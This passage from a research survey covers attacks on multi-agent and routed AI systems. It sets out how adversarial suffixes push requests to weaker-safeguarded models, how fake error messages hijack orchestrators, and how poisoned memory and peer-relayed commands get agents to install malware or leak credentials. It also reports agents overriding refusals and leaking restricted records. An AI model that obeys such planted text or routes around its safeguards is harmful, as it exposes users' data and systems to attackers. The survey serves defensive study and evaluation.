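Here $I_{\text{acc}}(s)$ is 1 if the part concerns an account and 0 otherwise, and $I_k(s)$ is 1 if it contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. $\alpha$ is the probability that the router sends an account question to the compromised agent without the trigger, and $\rho$ is the amount the trigger adds to that probability. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.4, an account question has a 20% chance of reaching the compromised agent without the trigger and a 60% chance with it. A question about flights has no chance of reaching that agent, with or without the trigger.

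Arif and colleagues compared four conditions: neither component, the trigger alone, the template alone, and both. They ran 50 trials per configuration and counted a trial as successful if the compromised agent's output contained a reserved marker word. They then optimised the positions of the trigger and the hidden text, and the value of $\rho$. On three small open models, averaged over three ways of connecting the agents, the full attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of trials before optimisation and 60% to 65% afterwards.

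Two newer models gave similar results. With GPT-5-mini, success rose from 22% when $\rho$ was 0 to 51% at 0.4 and 73% at 0.8. With Llama-4-Scout, it rose from 19% to 47% and then 69%. Neither component alone produced the marker in more than 5% of trials on these two models. But on the small models, the optimised template alone sometimes produced it in 40% or 50% of trials.

These figures depend heavily on $\rho$, which the experimenters built into the router. They argue that it represents how real routers respond to keywords and phrasing, but acknowledge that they did not test a production router. The experiment therefore measures how much more often the attack succeeds if wording influences the router, but not how much wording influences real routers. Unit 42's demonstrations are better evidence on that point because they used a router that AWS customers could deploy.

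The study also tested five small filter models: PromptGuard and four versions of Llama Guard. Most detected a fair share of the attacks before optimisation. Afterwards, detection fell sharply for all five, and almost to zero for the smaller ones, even though the optimisation did not reward avoiding detection. This is a reason to distrust a filter tested only against a fixed set of messages. It does not show that Bedrock's guardrail would fail in the same way, because Arif and colleagues did not test it and their attacker could hide half of the attack inside an agent.

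Two other defences had modest effects on GPT-5-mini. Restricting agents to an approved list of tools reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the part of the request it needed reduced it to 58%. But the first result is little evidence about permissions, because the experiment counted a success whenever a marker word appeared in the agent's text, and an agent can write a word without calling any tool. The tool restriction could have prevented every harmful operation and still had only a small effect on the measured success rate.

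### Where the fault lies

Reaching a privileged agent is harmful only if its tools act without checking the user's permissions. Tools can also skip this check when nobody is attacking and the router has chosen the right agent.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *EAIR*, a study of how agents' interactions go wrong inside companies. An employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question, and the assistant passes it to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can retrieve records that the employee is not allowed to see in full. Across 90 runs with ten models, restricted information reached the employee in 70. The specialist had a channel for asking what the employee was allowed to see, but never used it for that purpose.

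Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in all but three. The models' judgement about what was confidential was a poor substitute for the company's rules. They kept salaries from the employee in all 30 runs about human resources, but let performance ratings through in 21.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this happens because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. A specialist that receives a request from the company's own assistant therefore tends to treat it as approved. When Ma and colleagues changed the system to send the employee's verified permissions with the request, none of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, and all 20 still produced an answer. They tested this change with only one model setup and an innocent employee, and have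 not yet tested it against someone trying to defeat it.

The shop could put the check in the tool that the refunds agent calls to make a payment. A tool that checks only that the order exists and that the amount is under $500 would pay the dishonest customer's $480. Checking the logged-in user's permissions would block the payment even if the message had persuaded the agent, because customers can't authorise refunds.

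Making the router harder to fool would not solve this. A customer who sincerely wants a refund and doesn't know how the system works would write much the same message, and the refunds agent is a sensible place to send it. The shop could stop the router from sending customer messages there, but then customers could not start a refund claim with that agent, and an orchestrator might still call it after reading a report from the orders agent.

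The general precautions Unit 42 recommends also leave a gap here. Narrow roles and minimal privileges would keep the refunds agent away from unrelated data, but it would still need permission to issue refunds. Checks on the format and type of a tool's inputs would catch a malformed order number but accept a valid one with a permitted amount. Because these measures apply to every customer alike, the shop also needs to limit what the agent will do for this particular customer.

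A check inside the payment tool protects only what goes through that tool. It would not have stopped the sample application's agents from describing their instructions, and it does not stop a user from getting a forbidden answer from a less carefully guarded model.

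## Requests written to reach a model with weaker safeguards

Companies often serve a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one through the same chat window, so a user who wants a harmful answer may try to steer the request to whichever model refuses less.

### Scores and thresholds

The router that chooses between two such models scores each query, usually by estimating the chance that the strong model will give the better answer, and compares the score with a threshold. The operator scores a sample of typical queries and picks the threshold that would send an affordable share of them, perhaps half, to the strong model. The right threshold depends heavily on what people ask. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that routers with thresholds set on general chat questions sent about 98% of exam questions and school maths problems to the strong model.

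*Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an attacker can change which model answers a request. A user asks for the capital of France. The router scores the question 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.64 for a cheaper Mistral model, so the Mistral model answers. When the attacker adds a short suffix that makes the question no harder, the scores become 0.56 and 0.44, and GPT-4 answers.

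If $S$ is the strong model's score, $\tau$ the threshold and $c$ the added text, the attacker has found a $c$ such that

$$S(q)<\tau\le S(q\oplus c),$$

where $q\oplus c$ is the query with the text attached. Here $\tau$ is 0.5. To reach the weak model, an attacker needs the opposite: text that brings a score from above the threshold to below it.

### Finding text that changes the score

Shafran and colleagues showed in January 2025 that putting one fixed piece of text before almost any query can make a router send it to the strong model. Their search for this text starts with ten identical tokens. In each round it picks one position at random, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps whichever version gets the highest score from the router. It stops after 100 rounds, or sooner if 25 rounds bring no improvement. The router scores the text without a question attached, so the attacker can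 run the search once and reuse the result. The text is gibberish, but it raises the score of most questions that follow it.

The tests covered four open-source routers. One looks up similar past questions, one uses matrix factorisation (a technique common in recommendation systems), one is a text classifier built on the older language model BERT, and one is a newer language model that rates difficulty. Of the questions that would have gone to the weak model, the added text sent an average of 94% to the strong one, ranging from 73% to 100% depending on the router and the set of questions. No question moved from the strong model to the weak one, and the strong model mostly answered normally despite the added gibberish.

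This search requires the router's numerical scores, which outsiders rarely have. Shafran and colleagues therefore also tested text developed on one router against another. The average success rate fell to 70%, and the lowest rate for any pairing was 16%. All four routers were trained on the same data, which probably made the attack transfer more easily than it would between unrelated products.

Results on commercial routers in late 2024 varied widely. On Unify, the text moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's questions to the strong model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, it moved only 15% to 21% in the main test. On OpenRouter, some versions of the text moved every question to GPT-4o, and others had no effect.

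The researchers tried four instructions that plainly told the router to treat a question as complex, but these worked poorly. With the matrix factorisation router, all four sent every maths problem to the weak model. A router that only scores text does not follow instructions as a chatbot would, so an instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect.

### Working from the router's choices alone

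Tang and colleagues' attack, R2A, needs less access. It uses only the name of the model the router chose for each query, which commercial services commonly disclose so customers can understand their bills. The attacker sends 120 queries, records the choices, and trains a substitute router to imitate them. The substitute combines existing open-source routers with a small new one, and training adjusts how much each contributes. The existing routers help the substitute match a target of similar design from few examples, and the new router helps when the target's design is unfamiliar. Against one target, removing the new router cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 30%.

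The attacker then uses the substitute to search for a suffix. The search uses gradients, which estimate how changing each token would alter the score. It rescales them so that no single router in the mixture dominates. The search begins with one question and adds another each time the suffix works on all the questions so far. This favours a suffix that works in general over one that suits a particular question.

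On OpenRouter, the share of queries reaching a strong model rose from 27% to 74%, averaged over six sets of questions. The method of Shafran and colleagues reached 44%, only slightly more than the 42% reached by simply asking for step-by-step reasoning. The share without a suffix varied widely between runs on some question sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On five open-source routers, the average gain ranged from 7 to 49 percentage points. These figures include queries that would have reached a strong model anyway, so they are not comparable with the 94% above.

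Collecting the 120 choices for the attack cost only $0.98. The suffix nearly tripled the price per token on the two question sets where Tang and colleagues measured it. They did not systematically study attackers who want a less safe model.

### Three reasons to change the route

Sending easy questions to the strong model raises the operator's bill or gives a user better answers than they paid for. Sending hard questions to the weak model makes the answers worse, and sending it harmful questions may get around the strong model's refusals. Only the last gives the attacker something the system's owner meant to forbid, so success at the other two is little evidence that it works. Zhang and colleagues tested all three on the four routers that Shafran and colleagues had used.

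Raising costs was easiest, and an attacker with access to the router's scores could move 86% to 99% of the weak model's maths problems to the strong one. Lowering quality worked in 10% to 95% of cases, depending on the router. At the top of that range, the system's accuracy on maths problems fell from 38% to 15%. In both tests the attacker intercepted and altered other people's queries, and someone able to do that could probably cause worse harm than a bad choice of model.

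For the third aim, the attacker was an ordinary malicious user. Zhang and colleagues used their 250 harmful prompts, which had worked 76% of the time against the weak model and 10.4% of the time against the strong one. They set each router's threshold so that, before the attack, about half the prompts went to each model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

| Router | No added text | Text found using the router's scores | Text written by a language model |
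|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 45.2 | 52.4 | 47.3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8 | 73.4 | 63.7 |
| Similar past questions | 45.2 | 58.9 | 46.7 |
| Language model | 40.4 | 39.5 | 50.8 |

The last column is meant to represent an attacker who knows nothing about the router. A real outsider might do worse, because Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers to select the example questions that the language model worked from.

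Most of the variation in the table comes from how many prompts reached each model. If a share $w$ of prompts goes to the weak model, the overall rate of harmful answers is

$$H = w\,h_{\text{weak}}+(1-w)\,h_{\text{strong}},$$

where $h_{\text{weak}}$ and $h_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models' own rates. An even split gives 43%, close to the figures without added text. The best attack on the matrix factorisation router raised $w$ to 96%, for which the formula predicts 73.5%, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues measured. Steering alone could not have taken the rate past the weak model's 76%.

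Moving queries down was harder than moving them up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text, especially rare words, makes a query look more complex, which raises the score this attacker wants to lower. On the language-model router, the search that used the router's scores slightly reduced the number of harmful answers because more prompts reached the strong model. Shafran and colleagues had found the same difficulty when they searched for text that lowered scores. They moved 67% to 78% of the strong model's questions down on the matrix factorisation router but at most 5% on the language-model router, where up to 55% of the weak model's questions moved up instead.

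The evidence that rerouting defeats safeguards thus comes mainly from one router out of four, paired with an old open model. Zhang and colleagues ran that model on their own machine, and an attacker who only wanted its answers to harmful questions could do the same instead of manipulating a router. Rerouting is more useful when the weak model has access to private data or tools, or when users cannot reach it any other way.

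### The claim about GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower "thinking" model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to think hard.

Twelve days later, the security company Adversa AI argued in *PROMISQROUTE* that the opposite kind of request could defeat the model's safeguards. Its testers reported that GPT-5 refused a long jailbreak, but complied almost at once when they put a request for a quick, light conversation in front of the same jailbreak. When they selected the thinking model by hand, it refused after nearly a minute. They concluded that the request for speed had sent the jailbreak to a weaker model.

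This is a vendor's account of a handful of attempts. Adversa AI does not say how many trials it ran, and it inferred the change of model from the speed of the reply. It acknowledges that it could not be sure which model answered in an earlier test, where it had asked for an older model by name. The same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and the added words might have changed the model's response without affecting the route. GPT-5 also had weaknesses unrelated to routing. *AI Social Engineering*, a United Nations University article, reports that two other security teams got past GPT-5's safeguards within a day of its launch.

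Part of the claim also conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. Adversa AI wrote that prompts could reach GPT-4 or GPT-5-nano, and SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* added GPT-3.5 to the list. OpenAI's system card lists no model older than GPT-5 among the router's options and describes nano as a model for developers. Smaller "mini" versions handled requests after a user reached a usage limit.

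The basic idea is still plausible, because OpenAI built the router to respond to users' stated wishes and its fast model was easier to jailbreak. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts about nonviolent crime, the thinking model gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6%. Moving all such prompts from the thinking model to the fast model would have produced about thirteen times as many unsafe answers, an increase of about 6 percentage points. The gap between the two models that Zhang and colleagues used was 66 points.

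The safeguards outside the two models may also have differed. OpenAI describes automated monitors that checked all traffic to the thinking models for dangerous biological content, but does not mention the fast model in that description. An attacker whose prompt went to the fast model might have avoided those monitors, but would also have lost the thinking models' greater capability, which was the reason for the monitoring.

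OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to Adversa AI's claim. A week before the claim, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had fixed faulty routing, but the fix was a response to general complaints about GPT-5. SecurityWeek quoted only Adversa AI's chief executive. Zhang and colleagues later cited the claim as a real attack without testing it, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

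In the closest independent test, Tang and colleagues tried to move queries up to ChatGPT's thinking model. They took a suffix developed against OpenRouter and added it to 50 ordinary questions in ChatGPT's automatic mode. ChatGPT did not show which model had answered, so they relied on indirect signs. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers produced with the suffix 64% of the time, but with only 50 questions this is weak evidence by itself. The wording of the answers also shifted towards the thinking model's style, and in one example reasoning time rose from zero to 51 seconds. Together, these signs make it likely that added text could influence the router, but they don't show that anyone could use it to escape safeguards.

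By the time of that test, ChatGPT also had an "Instant" mode, so a user who wanted the fast model could select it without manipulating the router. OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to combine the two models' abilities in a single model soon, so this description of its products may be entirely out of date.

### Detecting altered queries

The gibberish that these searches produce has high perplexity, meaning that it is hard for a language model to predict, so a filter can often detect it. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97% of altered maths problems and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they changed the search to also aim for normal perplexity, the same filter caught none. The smoother text was less effective against some routers but still rerouted most queries in nearly every test.

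They also considered having a capable language model inspect or paraphrase every query, but this could cost as much as the router saves. A cheaper option is to watch for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, though an attacker could spread queries over many accounts. This would help even less against someone seeking weaker safeguards, because their messages would go to the cheap model along with everyone else's simple questions.

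Zhang and colleagues built a dedicated detector, RerouteGuard, which pairs each new query with four ordinary ones. A small neural network predicts whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind, and the detector blocks the new query if most pairs don't match. The comparison was important because a version that classified each query alone wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal exam questions and maths problems. RerouteGuard caught almost every altered query, taking about nine milliseconds for each, and misclassified about 4% of genuinely complex questions.

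An attacker who could read the detector's output and adapt to it never succeeded. An attacker who had full knowledge of how the detector worked succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, down from at least 86% without the detector.

However, these results concern attacks meant to raise costs. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on simple questions because such an attacker would alter those, and they measured how often these questions still reached the strong model. None of the test sets contained harmful prompts, so the near-perfect scores don't show whether RerouteGuard would catch someone steering a harmful request to a weaker model. The tests also used the same three methods of altering queries as the training data. If a polite request for a quick reply is enough to change the route, a detector would have to block wording that many honest users write.

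### The same safeguards on every route

Adversa AI proposes two remedies that don't depend on recognising an attack. One is to stop choosing the model based on a message's text. The router could still use the customer's account type or an explicit setting, but it could no longer match each question to the cheapest adequate model. Sending everything to the strong model would be slower and more expensive.

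The other remedy is to put the same safety filter on every route. This reduces what an attacker gains by steering, even if the router remains easy to fool. Suppose a filter caught nine in ten harmful answers from either of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The rate of harmful answers would fall from 76% to 7.6% for the weak model and from 10.4% to about 1% for the strong one. An attacker would still be about seven times as likely to succeed with the weak model, but would fail more than nine times in ten. The advantage would disappear completely only if the two models were equally hard to misuse. Neither Adversa AI nor Zhang and colleagues tested a shared filter, and a real one might miss more of one model's harmful answers than the other's.

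### Routers that are meant to improve safety

Some routers deliberately send risky requests to a safer model. An unofficial, self-published study, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, argues that ChatGPT did this with sensitive conversations, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's system. Such a router could in principle protect against the attacks described above, so it matters how well researchers can tell whether one works.

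In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found a flaw in a common way of judging routers. Researchers compare a router with the best single model, since a router that does worse than one fixed model is hardly worth running. But in one major benchmark, that model is chosen after the test results are known, while an operator has to choose beforehand.

The flaw matters little when the test requests resemble those used to tune the router, but much more under distribution shift, when they do not. Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests, and repeatedly held back whole categories of request for testing. The models picked in hindsight gave no harmful answers. The router gave harmful answers 8.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the models that had looked safest on the remaining categories. The router therefore did worse than a model chosen in hindsight,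 but modestly better than one an operator could have chosen.

Hindsight made a difference of 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points when the test categories were new, and 0.3 to 3 points when the researchers split the requests at random, depending on how many models were available. Bhatti and Vaddina selected seven safety datasets by rules fixed in advance, and the effect passed their main registered statistical test on only three. They also consider an attacker who forces some requests onto a cheap model, but they assume the attacker can do this, citing Zhang and colleagues, and do not measure it.

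Even with a fair comparison, routing added little safety on these benchmarks. In most of the model groups that Bhatti and Vaddina tried, the router sent every request in the new categories to the same model that an operator would have picked without a router. An operator who cares mainly about safety might therefore do nearly as well with one carefully chosen model, and attackers would have no route to change. That system could be less helpful, though, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

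Routing also showed little promise for agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents encounter hostile instructions while using tools. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router would reduce harm on it by at most two percentage points if it had to choose a model before the work began. Such a router can use only the user's request, because the hostile text arrives later, in the result of a tool call.

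## Hostile content that redirects an orchestrator

Hostile text that arrives mid-task is too late to influence a one-time router, but it can still influence an orchestrator. An attacker can therefore reach a privileged agent without using the system, by putting text in a web page, file or email that someone else's agents later read. The user, who was the attacker in the previous two sections, is now the victim. While carrying out the user's ordinary request, the system uses their computer, files or passwords on the attacker's behalf. An attack in which hostile content changes which agents a system calls, or in what order, is called control-flow hijacking.

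### From a web page to an agent that runs code

Triedman and colleagues demonstrated the attack in March 2025 on systems in which one agent read files or web pages and another ran code. This division looks prudent because the agent that reads outside text can't run programs.

The attack starts when a user asks for something like a summary of a page and the orchestrator sends the reading agent to fetch it. The attacker has filled the page with text that imitates an error message, such as a notice that the content is unavailable until a certain program has run. The reading agent only needs to do its normal job of reporting this text, without obeying it. The orchestrator takes the report to mean that the step has failed and looks for a way around the problem. One of its agents can run programs, so it directs that agent to run this one. The attacker's code then runs with whatever access the code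 agent has.

If $c$ is the page, $A$ the reading agent, $s_t$ its report, $g$ the user's goal and $h_t$ the record of work so far, the orchestrator's next choice is

$$a_{t+1}=R(g,h_t,s_t),\qquad s_t=A(c).$$

The attacker controls only $c$ and cannot message the orchestrator, but the reading agent can, and it builds its message from $c$.

An agent sends the orchestrator a page's text (data) and any report that the page failed to load (metadata) as ordinary sentences in the same message. A page that contains a convincing fake failure report can therefore make the orchestrator mistake data for metadata.

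Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem. The orchestrator accepts reports from the reading agent but not from the page's author, and the reading agent uses that access on the author's behalf. The orchestrator then becomes a confused deputy too. It has permission to call the code agent, which the page's author lacks, and it makes the call because of what the author wrote. Neither agent has broken a rule about who may contact whom.

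### Results of the original experiments

The experiments used three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) and four then-current models, with ten runs of each variant. On average, the web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, while already known kinds of indirect prompt injection succeeded in about 0% to 1%.

The averages in the paper's first version do not match the means of the per-model results beside them, so they are only a rough guide. Ten runs is also a small sample, since five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But the gap between the two kinds of attack is far too large for either problem to explain. With GPT-4o, the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Attacks succeeded every time against some combinations of model and orchestrator.

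The known injections probably did badly because they contain a harmful order for the reading agent, which the model may recognise and the agent may have no tool to carry out. A false error message contains no order for the reading agent and leaves the orchestrator to find the harmful step itself. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, though, because it was designed for these systems and the older injections came from elsewhere.

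Some systems completed attacks that their individual agents had refused. An orchestrator treats a refusal like any other failed step, and may respond by giving the step to a different agent or describing it differently. A single agent's safeguards are therefore weak evidence of the whole system's safeguards.

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) tested centralised systems built on GPT-4o and described orchestrators overriding a refusal as a critical but infrequent failure. In a significant proportion of the successful attacks, no agent recognised or refused the harmful request. The problem was worst in Magentic, where the orchestrator receives a detailed plan and delegates the steps without reconsidering whether the plan as a whole is harmful. A single step of such a plan may look harmless to the agent that receives it.

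Triedman and colleagues found that AutoGen systems were also vulnerable when agents took turns in a fixed order. Hostile text can't influence which agent goes next in these systems. The code agent still gets its turn, though, and by then the hostile text is already in the conversation it reads. A fixed order would help if it excluded the code agent, but it doesn't limit what the included agents do with text that earlier ones pass along.

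Running the code agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, limits the damage. The attacker's code can't reach the rest of the user's computer, but it can still send out any sensitive data the user has put in the container.

### Memory and loops

The attack described so far ends when the task does. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in July 2025, describes ways to make it last longer. The company built pajaMAS, a collection of small vulnerable systems, with Google's Agent Development Kit to show how such attacks work. The collection doesn't include success rates, so it is evidence that these attacks can happen but not of how often they do.

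In one demonstration, the web agent can save the user's preferences. A hostile page gets it to save a false preference for sending any code found on a page straight to the code agent without the user's confirmation. Nothing harmful happens at that point. When the user later asks about a different page that contains code, the web agent follows the saved preference as if it were the user's own. Anyone who investigates the second page might find no instruction to delegate, because that instruction is now in the agent's memory, recorded as the user's preference.

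Trail of Bits suggests letting agents store only values from a short approved list. A weather agent, for example, might store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". This works where a designer can list the useful values in advance, which is hard for an assistant meant to learn its user's habits.

Loops between agents cause a related problem. In another demonstration, the code agent can create web pages, the web agent can read them, and the web agent can call the code agent. A hostile page supplies code that creates a second page on the user's own machine. A comment in that code directs the code agent to send the web agent to the second page, which plants the false preference. Because the system created the second page itself, a filter on outside pages might never examine it.

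Even a filter on all web content can miss a hostile instruction that a user pastes into the chat. Trail of Bits built a system in which a model checked web content for attacks, then put a hostile instruction in a web address, after the "#" that normally points to a part of a page. When a user pasted the address into the chat, the filter did not catch the instruction because it was designed for hostile text from web pages.

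In another demonstration, the code agent leaks medical records that it has no permission to access. The web agent reads the records and later visits a page containing unfinished code. It completes the code using the records and passes the result to the code agent, which runs it and sends the records to the attacker.

Trail of Bits advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents, since a fixed workflow with a few model calls can do many of the same jobs. If they do, it recommends that high-privilege agents not trust unchecked output from low-privilege ones, and that software outside the model check where a request came from before acting on it. Its own systems are deliberately vulnerable, but researchers have also found low-privilege agents that could trigger high-privilege ones in products from ServiceNow and Google.

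### Do models trust other agents too much?

After an orchestrator is hijacked, the attack still depends on the privileged agent complying. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models comply more readily when a request comes from another agent. An earlier version of the paper reported that 82% of 17 models obeyed a malicious command from a peer agent. The latest version reports that all 18 models tested did.

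The researchers tried to get each model to install malware in three ways. In the first, a malicious user sent the command directly to an agent with terminal access. In the second, an honest user asked a question, and the agent found the command hidden in a document as tiny white text on a white background. In the third, the agent that read the document had no terminal access and had to pass the command to a second agent that did. The direct command worked on 17 of the 18 models, the command read from a document on 15, and the command passed between agents on all 18. In the two document attacks, the user also received a correct answer, so nothing looked wrong.

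These figures count a model as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded, out of as many as 18 (six versions of the prompt, with up to three runs each). That is a demanding standard. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, the model would still count as vulnerable with probability

$$1-(1-0.1)^{18}\approx 0.85.$$

The peer result doesn't depend entirely on this rule, because one version of the prompt worked on all 18 models. The most effective version in the document attack worked on 78% of them.

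There is much less evidence for the claim that models trust peers more than people. Most of the models failed all three tests, so their results can't show a difference. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted the direct request, the document or both, and then complied with a peer. Trust may not explain even these results. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so its obedience might reflect the role its developers had given it. The original text also urged the model to act immediately or to ignore what it knew, but the first agent passed on only the command, so a model that had learned to notice suspicious wording would have had less of it to notice.

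The explanation makes little difference to a system's owner, since real agents also have narrow roles and summarise what they pass on, but it matters more for the remedy. Developers could train models to be warier of their peers if the cause is trust in them, but if relaying a request removes the signs of where it came from, a warier model would still lack the information it needs.

The type of tool made a large difference. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. A malicious user or document could still smuggle an extra command into the tool's input, but a request from a peer could not, because the second agent extracted only the address it needed. Splitting the work made the system safer in this case. When the researchers substituted a file-searching program that can also run other programs, the peer attack worked on all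 three models again. A developer who relies on a narrow tool for protection has to know everything the tool can do.

Several agents can also mislead an orchestrator together. *MAStrike* (2026) gives an example in which a bank's system receives a request to reset an account's password to a value the attacker has chosen. An unfamiliar device and an unusual network address are among the signs of fraud, but the attacker has altered the prompts of two agents, and their reports are enough for the orchestrator to approve the reset. This attacker needs far more access than someone who only writes a web page. Still, the example suggests that collecting more reports is not enough to make an orchestrator safe, because it has to decide which ones to trust.

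### Tests on newer models

The models in those 2025 experiments are old, and nobody appears to have rerun the original web attack on their successors. Several 2026 studies test similar attacks on newer models, although not on the strongest ones now in use. These studies don't show that the attacks generally succeed less often. Some models have become much harder to fool, but the attacks succeed most of the time against others from the same period.

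The closest of these studies, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026), compares single agents with multi-agent systems on the same tasks. In the multi-agent system, built with CrewAI, a dispatcher sends each task to one of five specialists, such as a shopper or a researcher. Specialists can pass work to one another. Only a credential manager can open the user's saved passwords, and only a file handler can use the disk. The single agent has all the same tools. The attacker controls only web content and messages.

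In the first attack, an email contains a link to a shop whose login page imitates Amazon's, and the user asks the system to reply to the email and follow the link. The shopping agent sees what looks like an Amazon login page and asks the credential manager for an Amazon login. The credential manager fills in the real password, although the page's address is unrelated to Amazon.

The second attack is closer to the original control-flow hijack. The user asks the system to buy something and, if anything goes wrong, to find a fix on support forums and apply it. The checkout page returns an error, so the shopping agent calls the researcher, which finds a forum post planted by the attacker. Following the post's instructions, the researcher asks the file handler to save the data that keeps the user logged in, then makes a second request to upload it to the attacker's site. By then, the file handler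 no longer has the context showing that the file it saved is sensitive.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attacker obtained the complete password or login data. Each figure covers 36 runs, split equally among ordinary prompts, added security instructions, and a mode in which agents plan before acting.

| Model | Password: single agent | Password: several agents | Login data: single agent | Login data: several agents |
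|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 100 | 6 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 92 | 75 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 69 | 58 | 67 |

Restricting the passwords to one agent did not protect them. With GPT-5.4, the multi-agent system leaked them six times as often as the single agent did. The shopping agent had the information about the suspicious page and the credential manager had the password, but nothing made either agent consider the two together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar difference for the login data.

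GPT-5.2 appears to go the other way, but because of its agents' mistakes rather than greater care. Malla and Siby read the logs and found that in 22 of 26 failed attacks on the two GPT-based multi-agent systems, an agent had wrongly decided that it lacked a necessary tool, a mistake that would also have made a legitimate task fail.

The second scenario also favors the attacker. The user told the system to apply fixes from forums, so the agents were following instructions when they acted on the planted post. A more cautious user would have been harder to exploit.

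The third attack needs at least two agents. One hostile page requires the visiting agent to state its role and have a second agent verify it. The second agent then finds a page with instructions to hand a task back to the first. Each agent waits for the other, and CrewAI stops with an error. With ordinary prompts, this crashed every run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% with GPT-5.2 and 58% with GPT-5.4. It never crashed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually recognised the second request as suspicious, though only after telling the first site its role. The attacker gains no privileges from a crash, and the error depends on how CrewAI handles unfinished requests. However, the attack confirms that a web page can determine which agent calls which.

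*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (October 2026) supports the explanation based on metadata, although it tests a single agent that uses several skills (packages of instructions for particular jobs), not an orchestrator. On GPT-5.4, an attack spread over a chain of skills succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the unwanted objective was stated openly in one skill, a contrast similar to the one Triedman and colleagues found. Putting all the instructions for the task and the attack into one skill raised the success rate from 3.5% to only 17.4%.

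The researchers then changed a recorded status to mark the action as unauthorised. After that change, the attacks succeeded only 27.0% of the time on GPT-5.4. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, their success rate dropped to 20.0%, compared with 75.7% before. The agents were evidently relying on that record, which is a reason to keep it where hostile text can't alter it. Protecting the record wouldn't stop every attack, because one kind, which tampered with the agent's output, still worked on GPT-5.4 38.7% of the time after an explicit denial.

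Newer models can be more vulnerable than older ones. *PlanFlip* (2026) attacks the stage at which a multi-agent system writes its plan. Across four types of attack, the average success rate was 68% on GPT-5 and close to zero on the older GPT-4o. The attacks still changed GPT-4o's plans, though not in the way the attacker wanted, so side effects matter as well as the attacker's goal. DeepSeek-R1's plans did not change at all. The systems also had a critic, an agent that reviews the plan. The critic helped, since every attack succeeded on both models tested without one. However, it ran on the same model as the planner and often missed attacks that replaced GPT-5's goal or reordered its priorities.

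A hijack can also remove agents from a task. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes one that prevents the system from calling agents it would normally use. Skipping an agent could be as valuable to an attacker as reaching one if the skipped agent checks for fraud. All four of the study's attack types succeeded more than 60% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini. The paper concludes that a pipeline's structure matters more than its model, because success varied about four times as much between attacks as between models. But that comparison shows only that the type of attack matters more than the choice among these three models.

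Tests of agents in general show larger differences between models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured attacks through outside content and found success rates of 66.2% for GPT-5.2, 58.1% for GPT-5.4, 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, each running on its own maker's software. One open model did better than the GPT models partly because it had trouble with long inputs and missed the hostile text, so a low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and that every model failed at least once.

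Adding security instructions helped some systems much more than others. In the third attack, they reduced crashes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 100% to 8%, but with GPT-5.2 only from 83% to 67%. In the second, they stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from leaking any login data, whereas without them the multi-agent version leaked it in an estimated 21 of the 24 runs. The planning mode didn't reliably help. In some runs, the extra reasoning strengthened the agents' belief that the attacker's request was a genuine requirement.

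Recognising an attack did not always stop it. Malla and Siby found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs of the second attack, across single-agent and multi-agent systems combined, but leaked the login data in 32%, so it did both in at least a quarter of runs. The warning came in the final answer, after the attacker already had the data.

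## Low-privilege agents that triggered high-privilege ones at ServiceNow and Google

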